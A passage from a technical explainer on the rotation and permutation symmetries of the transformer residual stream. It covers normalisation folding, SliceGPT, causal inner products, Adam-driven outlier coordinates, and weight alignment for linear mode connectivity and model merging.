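| Normalised vector | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Neuron's incoming weights | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Neuron's input | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Neuron's outgoing weights | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Stream after the neuron writes | (2, 4.24) | (−1.59, 4.41) |
| Length of that vector | 4.69 | 4.69 |

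The rotation spreads the French feature over both coordinates, but the neuron's input is the same, and so is anything a later layer computes.

### Why the gain comes first

If the same network has gains of 2 and 1, the original neuron receives 3 × 2.83 = 8.49. If we rotate the weights but leave the gains in place, the gains act on the wrong axes. They change (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the neuron receives only 5.66. Folding the gains into the weights before rotating makes the neuron's weights (6, 1), which rotate to (3.54, 4.95), and the neuron again receives 8.49.

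Without folding, a rotation Q preserves the network's function only if Q·diag(g)·Qᵀ is diagonal, so that new gains can replace the old ones. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if all the gains differ, this allows only reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips. Two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal in every normalisation step along the stream. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair, although up to 345 coordinates in a single step shared their gain with another coordinate.

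Even this smaller freedom matters in practice. Sweeney trained a small set of add-on weights to help Qwen2.5-1.5B judge the sentiment of film reviews, then moved them to a relabelled copy of the same model. When the add-on was reordered and its signs flipped to match the copy, accuracy was 94.4 per cent, against 94.5 per cent originally. When it was reordered without the sign flips, accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, the same as without the add-on.

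### From LayerNorm to RMSNorm

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm's subtraction of the average singles out one direction, (1, 1, …, 1). In two dimensions, subtracting the average turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). Rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), and subtracting the average then leaves (−0.71, 0.71).

Ashkboos and colleagues get round this by subtracting the average earlier. Let M be the matrix that subtracts from each entry the average of all the entries. Apart from ε, LayerNorm is

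LayerNorm(x) = √D·diag(α)·Mx / ‖Mx‖ + β

where α is a list of gains and β a list of offsets. The stream x is a sum of embeddings and layer outputs, and M is linear, so we can apply M to each of them as it enters the stream: E → M·E, W_out → M·W_out and b_out → M·b_out. Every stream vector then already has an average of zero, and only the division by length is left. The gains fold into the next reading matrix as before, and W_in·β joins that layer's bias. The result is an RMSNorm network with the same outputs, and any orthogonal Q can rotate it.

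The conversion discards the part of the stream along (1, 1, …, 1). This doesn't change what the network computes, because every layer and the final output receive the stream through LayerNorm, which would have removed that part.

Skipping the conversion can change the model's output. When Sweeney flipped the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the token scores changed by as much as 105.8. Allowed relabellings of seven other models changed their token scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

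### Choosing axes for compression

SliceGPT makes language models smaller by using the freedom to choose the residual stream's axes. Ashkboos and colleagues first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms in the original weights. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, rose into the thousands after a few deletions. They then ran sample text through the model, found the axes along which the activations were largest on average, rotated the stream onto those axes and deleted the ones with the smallest activations. Deleting a quarter of the dimensions this way raised perplexity from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT 66B and from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama-2 70B.

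The rotation is exact, so all of this damage comes from the deletions. The best axes differed between blocks, so Ashkboos and colleagues gave each block its own rotation and inserted an extra matrix into the stream to convert between the rotations. The sliced model's architecture therefore differs slightly from the original.

*QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to run models with four-bit numbers. In both applications, changing the axes of the stream leaves the model's function unchanged but affects how easily the model can be compressed.

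### What stays fixed

Besides lengths and angles, a rotation preserves the product of a later layer's reading matrix and an earlier layer's writing matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, since W_in·Qᵀ·Q·W_out = W_in·W_out. Individual coordinates change, and the number of zeros among them can change too. For example, rotating the sparse vector (2, 0) by 45° gives (√2, √2), which has no zeros.

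The table compares rotations with general invertible matrices, for which the reading weights are multiplied by the inverse matrix. Its entries largely follow the audit of common measurements in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026).

| Quantity | Any rotation | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one coordinate | changes | changes |
| Number of nonzero coordinates | changes | changes |
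| Length of a vector | fixed | changes |
| Cosine similarity of two directions | fixed | changes |
| Dimension of a subspace | fixed | fixed |
| Whether one subspace contains another | fixed | fixed |
| Product of a write and a later read | fixed | fixed |

These facts describe what the architecture allows. Training can still favour some axes over others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed this effect to the Adam optimiser.

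### Stretching the space

Without the normalisation step, the proof would work for any invertible matrix A, with A applied to everything written to the residual stream and A⁻¹ to everything read from it. Cosine similarities could then change, as they did in Cain's experiment. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.8.

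A stretch also transforms two kinds of vector differently, although both are stored as lists of numbers. A feature direction v, which a layer adds to the stream, becomes A·v. A probe w, which measures a feature through the sum wᵀv, must become (A⁻¹)ᵀ·w for the reading to stay the same. If v and w are both (1, 1), the stretch turns v into (3, 1) and w into (0.33, 1). The reading is still 2, but the cosine between them drops from 1 to 0.6. For a rotation, (A⁻¹)ᵀ equals A, so both vectors change in the same way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the probe that detects it can be almost at right angles, unless the lengths of both are also limited. Yao and colleagues conclude that adding a probe to an activation, a common way to steer a model, depends on a choice of geometry that researchers rarely state.

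That choice is an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so defines lengths and angles. The usual dot product is uᵀv, and the general form is uᵀ·M·v for a symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Real transformers have a normalisation step, so ordinary cosines in the stream don't depend on the choice of rotation. Cosines inside attention heads do depend on the choice of basis, because the architecture allows stretches between queries and keys. But the stream's invariance to rotation doesn't make the dot product the right measure of similarity there. Each layer receives the stream after its gains have stretched it, and different layers have different gains. Angles measured relative to how the activations vary would also be unchanged by rotation, so using ordinary cosines is an assumption about which differences between vectors matter.

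### The last step before the output

At the output, the training objective leaves the geometry open even with normalisation. Let h be the final activation, after normalisation, and u_y the unembedding vector of token y. The model gives token y a probability proportional to exp(hᵀu_y). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider the change

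u_y → A·u_y + c, h → (A⁻¹)ᵀ·h

for any invertible A and any constant vector c. The new score is hᵀu_y plus a term that contains c but not y. That term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and all the probabilities stay the same. Training depends on h and u_y only through these probabilities, so it cannot single out an inner product.

An actual transformer cannot make every such change by adjusting its weights, because it has no free matrix between the final normalisation step and the unembedding. The argument shows that the training objective does not depend on A, but it does not show the same for the architecture.

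Park and colleagues fix the geometry with an extra principle about concepts. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. Male/female and English/French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not. A *causal inner product* is one that puts separable concepts at right angles. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. With enough separable concepts to span the space, this leads to

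⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ·C⁻¹·v

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. This is the same as *whitening* the vectors, stretching the space until they vary equally in all directions, and then taking the ordinary dot product. It removes the dependence on A. When the vectors become A·u + c, their covariance becomes A·C·Aᵀ, and the two changes cancel for any difference between unembedding vectors.

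The rule also turns a measuring direction into a steering direction by multiplying it by C⁻¹. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues estimated 27 concept directions from word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, except those for related concepts such as verb forms. Adding the male/female steering direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and in similar prompts adding it hardly affected the choice between "king" and "King".

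### Limits of the causal inner product

In d dimensions, the principle leaves d numbers in the inner product undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to one because they had no reason to prefer other values. Other values would keep the chosen separable concepts at right angles but change the angles between other directions. The method also requires concepts that have two values and can be expressed as pairs of single-token words, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes.

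The right angles are weak evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied the whitening to cases where right angles should not appear or should mean nothing. Words for joy came out at right angles to sadness rather than opposed to it. Right angles also appeared for nonsense categories and for unembedding vectors from an untrained, random matrix. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.02, so near-right angles are the default. The steering test is open to the same objection because it measures the same angles. Adding C⁻¹·v to the final activation changes the score of "King" relative to "king" by exactly the causal inner product of v with the difference between their unembedding vectors, so the score stays unchanged only when v is at right angles to that difference.

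In a more demanding test, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal's *Concepts Whisper* (2026) transferred concept directions from one language to another in 17 models, with and without whitening. Whitening with the true covariance did better than no whitening in 50.3 per cent of 68 comparisons. Whitening with a fake covariance, which had the same amounts of stretch but along random axes, did better in 51.0 per cent. The particular axes that Park and colleagues' rule picks out made no detectable difference to this task. Whitening can also remove information. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), it weakened the correlation between word vectors and human ratings of the words' meanings.

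In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) stop looking for one inner product that holds everywhere and instead call two final activations close if they lead to similar probabilities, which do not depend on A. To steer the model, they compute the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, add the probe to that average rather than to the activation, and look for the activation that would produce the new average. Under a change of coordinates, the probe and the average both change by A, so the edit has the same effect in any coordinates.

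One test on Gemma-3-4B was meant to move the prediction from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains". Adding the probe directly also shifted probability to the unrelated word "to", while the new method moved it between the verb forms. However, the method applies only to vectors that feed a softmax, and Park and colleagues' earlier paper did not cover intermediate layers either. Neither provides an inner product for the residual stream in the middle of a model, where researchers train most of their dictionaries.

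## Why trained models still favour some coordinates

Rotated copies of a transformer all compute the same function, but a training run produces only one of them. If the training procedure treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, the trained model can have unusual axes even though the architecture doesn't require them. MLP neurons are a simpler case because the architecture itself distinguishes their axes from other directions.

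### Neuron axes

An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that an entry-by-entry operation commutes with every rotation only if it is linear. The theorem concerns rules for updating weights, but the same algebra applies to neurons.

The axes also affect what a neuron can do with a feature. If a feature lies along the axis of one ReLU neuron, positive strengths pass through and negative strengths become zero, so the network can apply a threshold to that feature alone. If the feature instead lies along the diagonal (0.71, −0.71), its positive and negative strengths produce outputs on different axes. At strength 2, the two neurons receive (1.41, −1.41) and output (1.41, 0). At strength −2, they receive (−1.41, 1.41) and output (0, 1.41). A network can therefore gain from aligning features with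 neurons, although superposition may still leave several features on the same neuron.

### Outliers in the residual stream

The residual stream has no such nonlinear step, so we would expect a feature to point in a random direction relative to the axes. In a stream with d dimensions, its component along a typical axis would be about 1/√d of its length, which is under 3 per cent for 1,280 dimensions. But Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than any other.

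In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions. They called a value an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6, and counted the dimensions with at least one outlier in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The count grew in later layers, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions.

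Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured *kurtosis*, which indicates how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

Here the xᵢ are the coordinates of one activation and μ is their average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A few extreme values raise the kurtosis sharply because each deviation from μ is taken to the fourth power.

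The test works because, if each feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation should have a kurtosis of about 3, as in a normal distribution. One can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same normal distribution, then rescaling the vector to length one. An activation is a weighted sum of such vectors, and sums of normal variables are also normal.

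Suppose 1,279 coordinates come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the last coordinate is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. After a random rotation, the outlier adds only about 0.56 to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. In their model, Elhage and colleagues found a kurtosis far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after they rotated the same activations at random.

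A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because features that lie along the axes could have normally distributed strengths.

### Normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm, because it subtracts the average across coordinates and applies a separate gain to each one, and both operations depend on the axes. They trained a model without the subtraction and with a single gain for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

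The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store each number with limited precision and lose small values when they add them to large ones. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model at random and found that its loss, about 3.02, barely changed. The loss varied much more between random seeds.

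Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer used the same rotation to read from the stream and its inverse to write to it. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer does not need a privileged basis to work well.

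In both models, the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared once the rotation converted the activations to the coordinates in which the layers compute. With independent rotations, only slightly heavy tails remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates of the layers' weights rather than the coordinates that store the stream, and they become large only when many layers share the same coordinates.

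That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely remaining cause, but said that they could not show this conclusively and that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient, which it estimates from a small batch of data. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and moves the weight by

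−η·m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. At the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting the averages at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. Apart from ε, each weight therefore moves by exactly η, whatever the size of its gradient.

Take two weights with a gradient of (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. We can take a step directly, or we can rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, take the step and rotate back:

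| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Direct step | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Gradient after rotation | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Step in rotated coordinates | (−0.14, −0.28) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Same step, rotated back | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.14, 0) |

SGD makes the same update whether it works in the original or the rotated coordinates. Adam changes both weights when it works in the original coordinates, but only the first weight when it works in the rotated ones.

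In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a short proof that rotating the weights before an SGD step has the same effect as rotating them after it, for any number of weights. If R rotates the weights w, the gradient of the loss rotates with them, from ∇f(w) to R·∇f(w), so a step from R·w ends at R·(w − η∇f(w)). The same holds with momentum, which is a running sum of past gradients. The proof fails for Adam because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring the coordinates of a rotated vector differs from rotating the squares. Singh notes that Adam still commutes with reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates.

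With SGD, a rotation-invariant architecture and normally distributed starting weights, no orientation of the stream is more likely than any other. Adam removes this guarantee, but the algebra does not explain why Adam's steps should produce a few huge coordinates. Experiments are therefore needed to test the link to outliers.

Singh tested the effect of axes inside attention heads by training two transformers that began with the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys. Under gradient descent they remained equivalent, up to rounding. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as two copies that differed by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the relative distance between their query-key products was 56 per cent. The starting coordinates had therefore influenced which function the model learned under Adam.

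### Changing the optimiser

In a transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on the synthetic children's stories of the TinyStories dataset, Adam raised the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the residual stream above 100. SGD with momentum kept it near 0 throughout, and took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Since the losses were equal, the SGD model had not simply learned less. But Adam and SGD differ in more than their dependence on axes, and this was a very small model.

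In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) isolated the role of the axes with a modified optimiser, OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still scales each coordinate separately, but these coordinates are no longer aligned with the axes of the weights.

The comparison used GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Most of them had a modified softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. With ordinary softmax, the weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and in that case the head often attends to the first token.

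| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared gain | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one shared gain | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one shared gain | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one shared gain | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared gain | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |
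| OrthoAdam | one gain per coordinate | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared gain | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

RMSProp, like Adam, scales each weight's step by its own squared gradients. The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others. The first and fifth rows give the strongest evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis, since changing only the axes along which it scales steps lowered the kurtosis from 140 to 3 and hardly affected perplexity. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 for tokens after the first.

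The last three rows show that Adam is not the only cause. The outliers stayed both when Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm's dependence on the axes but kept Adam, and when Kaul and colleagues removed Adam's dependence but kept LayerNorm or separate gains. If either cause is enough on its own, removing one at a time will wrongly suggest that neither matters.

The softmax result is harder to explain, because softmax compares tokens and does not act on the stream's coordinates. In GPT-2 models, the outliers that remained with ordinary softmax were mostly at the first token. But in a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis of later tokens at about 170, the same as with Adam. The kurtosis fell to 6.9 only when the softmax changed too. This result does not fit well with Kaul and colleagues' view that attention to the first token is unrelated to the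 outliers.

Other changes to the optimiser have a similar effect to OrthoAdam. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that a lower learning rate, a larger ε or the SOAP optimiser slowed the growth of kurtosis. A large ε makes Adam's steps more nearly proportional to m, as in SGD with momentum, and SOAP applies Adam's scaling in a rotated basis.

Maes and colleagues used OrthoAdam's rotate-and-return procedure to measure training speed rather than outliers. Randomly rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16 per cent for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96 per cent for a small image transformer. It hardly affected ResNet-50, a different type of image network. Rotations within single layers slowed training less, and rotations among the weights leading into one neuron did not slow it at all. Adam therefore benefits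 from the usual axes in transformers, but GPT-2 trained faster still when the researchers chose axes from the gradients.

Models trained with newer optimisers such as Muon might have less privileged axes, but we cannot assume that they have no privileged basis. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, describe Muon as state of the art for training language models, and Singh shows that Muon's steps commute with rotations. However, *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026) follows the usual practice of applying Muon only to the transformer matrices and training all other weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Those other weights include the token embeddings, which write directly to the stream.

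### Reading concepts from raw coordinates

If training favours the stream's axes, individual coordinates might have a meaning. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla claimed that they do, and that researchers can read concepts from their signs without training an SAE. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) revised and extended the work in *The Signs Were Always There*.

The method runs every token in the vocabulary through the model separately and records whether each coordinate is positive or negative. For a concept such as "animal", it takes 50 example tokens and finds the coordinates whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores any token by the share of those coordinates that have the expected sign.

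The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random member of the concept scores higher than a random non-member. In four language models, the average AUC over about 175 concepts was at least 0.998. On a smaller set of held-out examples, the signs scored 0.990 and the best single SAE latent scored 0.971, a much smaller gap than in the first version, where the scores were 0.952 and 0.824. The SAE was better at classifying whole documents with a single dictionary entry, with 89.1 per cent accuracy against 83.7.

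These results show that signs carry a lot of information, but they are weak evidence that the standard axes are special. If two vectors are at an angle θ, a random axis gives them opposite signs with probability θ/π. Vectors 60 degrees apart differ in about a third of their signs in any randomly chosen basis, compared with half for unrelated vectors at right angles. Tokens with similar activations will have similar signs whichever axes we use.

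Another result has the same problem. Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every coordinate of the final activation with its sign (+1 or −1), and the model kept 56 to 94 per cent of its top-five accuracy at predicting the next token. But when a vector's coordinates are normally distributed, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original, so keeping only the signs would preserve much of the direction in a random basis too.

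The main controls do not establish whether the method depends on privileged axes. Untrained models scored much lower, which shows that training creates the concepts, and shuffling the signs among coordinates reduced prediction accuracy to zero, as it would in any basis. A direct test would rotate the activations at random and repeat the search for concepts. The method also works about as well on the value vectors inside attention heads, whose axes the architecture leaves completely free. Adam may have privileged those axes too, or the method may not need privileged axes.

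Interventions give stronger evidence that the model uses the sign patterns. Reversing a concept's signs usually lowered the scores of its tokens by about 5 to 24, while reversing equally many random signs had much less effect. But Nalagatla found that reversing a single coordinate had no effect, and that roughly 200 to 500 had to be reversed together before one appeared. The coordinates assigned to a concept also differed from layer to layer, with an average overlap of only 0.042. Nalagatla claims only that the standard basis is good enough for reading concepts, not that it is unique or optimal.

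### Privilege that follows the prediction

Guda proposes a different kind of privilege in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). The reference direction is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict, so it changes with the text. Guda removes this direction from the activations and sorts the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts. The few directions with the most variation form a group called D, the next few form S, and the remaining thousands form F.

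At about 70 per cent of the model's depth, Guda scrambled one group at a time by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every step of text generation. Across ten instruction-tuned models, scrambling D changed the first generated token for 64 per cent of prompts. The output first diverged after an average of 1.17 tokens for D, 5.63 for S and 22.86 for a random group of 12 directions. Scrambling D also changed the kind of response (for instance, from continuing a story to asking what the user wanted) in 42.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent for S.

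The order of these effects may have little to do with the predicted token. D contains the directions with the most variation, so scrambling it is likely to disturb the activation more. Guda also reports that the prediction direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, but near-right angles are typical in a space with thousands of dimensions. Removing a direction nearly at right angles to D hardly changes D.

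Better support comes from measuring how folded the activations are within each group, by comparing distances between near neighbours with distances overall. Sorting by variation alone reproduced about 80 per cent of the trend across the groups on the simplest prompts, but only 46 per cent on the most diverse. Guda acknowledges that the comparison still depends on other tokens as reference directions, that the random control is imperfect and that the scrambling tests cover only one depth. In one of the ten models, scrambling S changed the first token more often than scrambling D.

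Even if the finding is correct, it does not identify a privileged basis. If we rotate the stream and the unembedding vectors together, the prediction direction rotates too, and its relation to D, S and F stays the same. By contrast, outlier coordinates disappear under the same rotation.

### Special axes and the list of features

An axis can stand out statistically without representing a concept. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser, because the same ones are large whatever the input. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) instead finds that outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens, a useful default when predicting text. Models trained with OrthoAdam lack these outliers but predict about as well, so this default does not seem to need its own axis. An outlier dimension that does provide the default makes many common words more likely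 at once and need not correspond to a single property of the input.

Agreeing on the axes would also not settle the number of features. The catalogues of Nalagatla and colleagues contain between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts, depending on how much two concepts may overlap before the method merges them.

A privileged basis narrows the choice of coordinates, but even with the axes fixed, we can split an activation into parts in more than one way. The coordinates would determine the parts only if every feature lay along its own axis, which is impossible in a layer with more features than dimensions.

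## Whether independently trained networks match once symmetries are removed

Two networks with the same architecture and training data end up with different weights if they start from different random seeds. Part of the difference is arbitrary, because training doesn't force both networks to order their neurons the same way or use the same axes for the residual stream. Researchers test whether anything else differs by replacing one network with a copy that computes the same function but has weights as close as possible to the other's, then averaging the two sets of weights. If the networks differ only by a symmetry, some copy matches the other network exactly, and the average performs as well as either one.

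### The loss barrier

Let L(θ) be the average loss of a network with weights θ on some dataset. For two networks A and B and a number λ between 0 and 1, researchers compare the loss of the mixed weights with the same mixture of the two losses:

L(λ·θ_A + (1 − λ)·θ_B) − [λ·L(θ_A) + (1 − λ)·L(θ_B)]

The *loss barrier* is the largest value of this difference along the line from B to A. Two networks with similar losses and a barrier close to zero are *linearly mode connected*.

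A loss barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. Suppose network A computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its first neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and its second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Network B is the same network with the neurons swapped. Averaging the weights of A and B makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the correct output is x and the loss is the squared error at x = 1, A and B both have a loss of 0, but the averaged network has a loss of 1. Swapping B's neurons back removes the barrier because the two networks then have identical weights.

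### Finding the alignment

To align the neurons of an MLP layer, researchers score every possible pair, with neuron i from A and neuron j from B:

score(i, j) = wᵢ·wⱼ + bᵢ·bⱼ + aᵢ·aⱼ

As before, w stands for incoming weights, b for the bias and a for outgoing weights. The best match is the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total score. Reordering neurons doesn't change the size of the weights, so this pairing also minimizes the squared distance between the two layers. In the example, leaving B's neurons in place scores −4 and swapping them scores 4. Finding the best pairing is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly without trying every ordering.

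The residual stream needs a rotation instead. Stack all the weights that read from or write to the stream into one matrix per network, R_A and R_B, with a column for each stream dimension. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

‖R_A − R_B·Q‖² = ‖R_A‖² + ‖R_B‖² − 2·trace(Qᵀ·R_Bᵀ·R_A)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. Write the singular value decomposition of R_Bᵀ·R_A as U·Σ·Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals that of (Vᵀ·Qᵀ·U)·Σ. The matrix in brackets is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when that matrix is the identity. This gives Q = U·Vᵀ, the solution of the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*.

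These steps depend on each other. Two neurons' weights can be compared only after both networks use the same stream axes, and the neuron rows of R_A and R_B correspond only after the neurons are paired. Finding the best alignment of all layers together is computationally intractable in general, so algorithms alternate between the steps. For attention heads, they compare the query-key and value-output products, which stay the same under the symmetries inside a head.

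### From permutations to rotations

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutations of hidden units alone explain the loss barriers between networks trained by SGD. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa supported the conjecture in 2022 with the Git Re-Basin matching algorithms, which removed the barrier between some image networks. According to *BUMP* (2026), this worked only for networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline, though later work extended it to other kinds of normalisation. The search can also stop at a local optimum, and *Model Merging* (2026) found that the accuracy of networks merged with Git Re-Basin varied by up to 10 per cent with the random seed of the matching procedure.

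Permutations alone were not enough to align transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues compared several alignment methods. They trained vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained two GPT-2-style language models, each with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, on a collection of books.

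*Activation matching* aligns the networks by comparing their activations on the same inputs. *Weight matching* uses the assignment and Procrustes steps above and needs no data. *Learned matching* starts from the weight-matching solution and improves it by gradient descent. At each step it mixes the two networks with a λ between 0.4 and 0.6, measures the loss of the mixture on training data, and adjusts the permutations and the rotation to lower that loss. In one variant, learned matching could reorder the stream's coordinates but not rotate them. The table gives the barriers on test data:

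| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the language models, a barrier of 4.35 multiplies perplexity by about 77, and a barrier of 0.41 multiplies it by about 1.5. Weight matching with a rotation, which used no data, did about as well as learned matching without one. On CIFAR-10, learned matching removed the barrier within two passes through the data when it started from weight matching, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when it did not.

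Theus and colleagues also examined the rotation that weight matching had found. A rotation of a high-dimensional space splits the space into planes and turns each plane by its own angle. In this rotation, the angles were spread almost evenly around the circle, as they would be for a random rotation. Learned matching then left the pairing of neurons and heads essentially unchanged and adjusted the rotation, mostly by angles of less than 45 degrees.

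Evenly spread angles alone do not distinguish a rotation from a reordering. A permutation that moves k coordinates around a cycle has k equally spaced angles, so most large permutations would also have roughly evenly spread angles. The gap between the last two rows of the table is better evidence that the networks' axes differ by more than their order.

Sweeney found that sign flips account for part of the difference. In two models with about 10 million parameters, reordering the stream's coordinates lowered the barrier from 1.68 to 0.66, and allowing sign flips as well lowered it to 0.42. However, these models had trained for only 1,000 steps.

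### Larger models

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extend learned matching to much larger networks. Earlier methods transformed one network to match a fixed partner, but Li and Shen transform both and also use the invertible matrices inside attention heads. They take the pairing of neurons and heads from weight matching instead of learning it, because learning it is inefficient in large models.

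On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this gave barriers close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters. Small barriers remained for models with billions of parameters, so the largest language models still do not match exactly. A large vision transformer kept more than 69 per cent accuracy on ImageNet along the whole line. The original results were therefore not limited to very small transformers.

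### Merging models that start together

Model merging is the main practical use of alignment, but it is often a weak test of the conjecture because the merged networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Such networks share all of their pretraining, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that networks that share just the early part of their training are often linearly connected without any alignment.

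Zhang and colleagues merged language models that had not been trained independently, since each set was fine-tuned from the same pretrained RoBERTa or DeBERTa weights. They used three standard merging methods and compared the scores with and without rotating the queries, keys, values and outputs inside each attention head. They did not rotate the residual stream. In 11 of 18 comparisons, rotation changed the score by no more than 0.03 points. The largest gain, from 10.80 to 23.30, came from averaging DeBERTa models and testing them on an unfamiliar dataset for recognising names.

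They also merged two pretrained vision transformers. Matching raised the plain average's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.60 to 10.22 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. With the best merging method, matching raised accuracy from 32.08 to 32.50 per cent. Rotations inside the heads brought the weights closer without making the merged image model useful. This matching method leaves the stream unrotated, so the result is consistent with the large effect of stream rotations in the table.

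### What a low barrier can show

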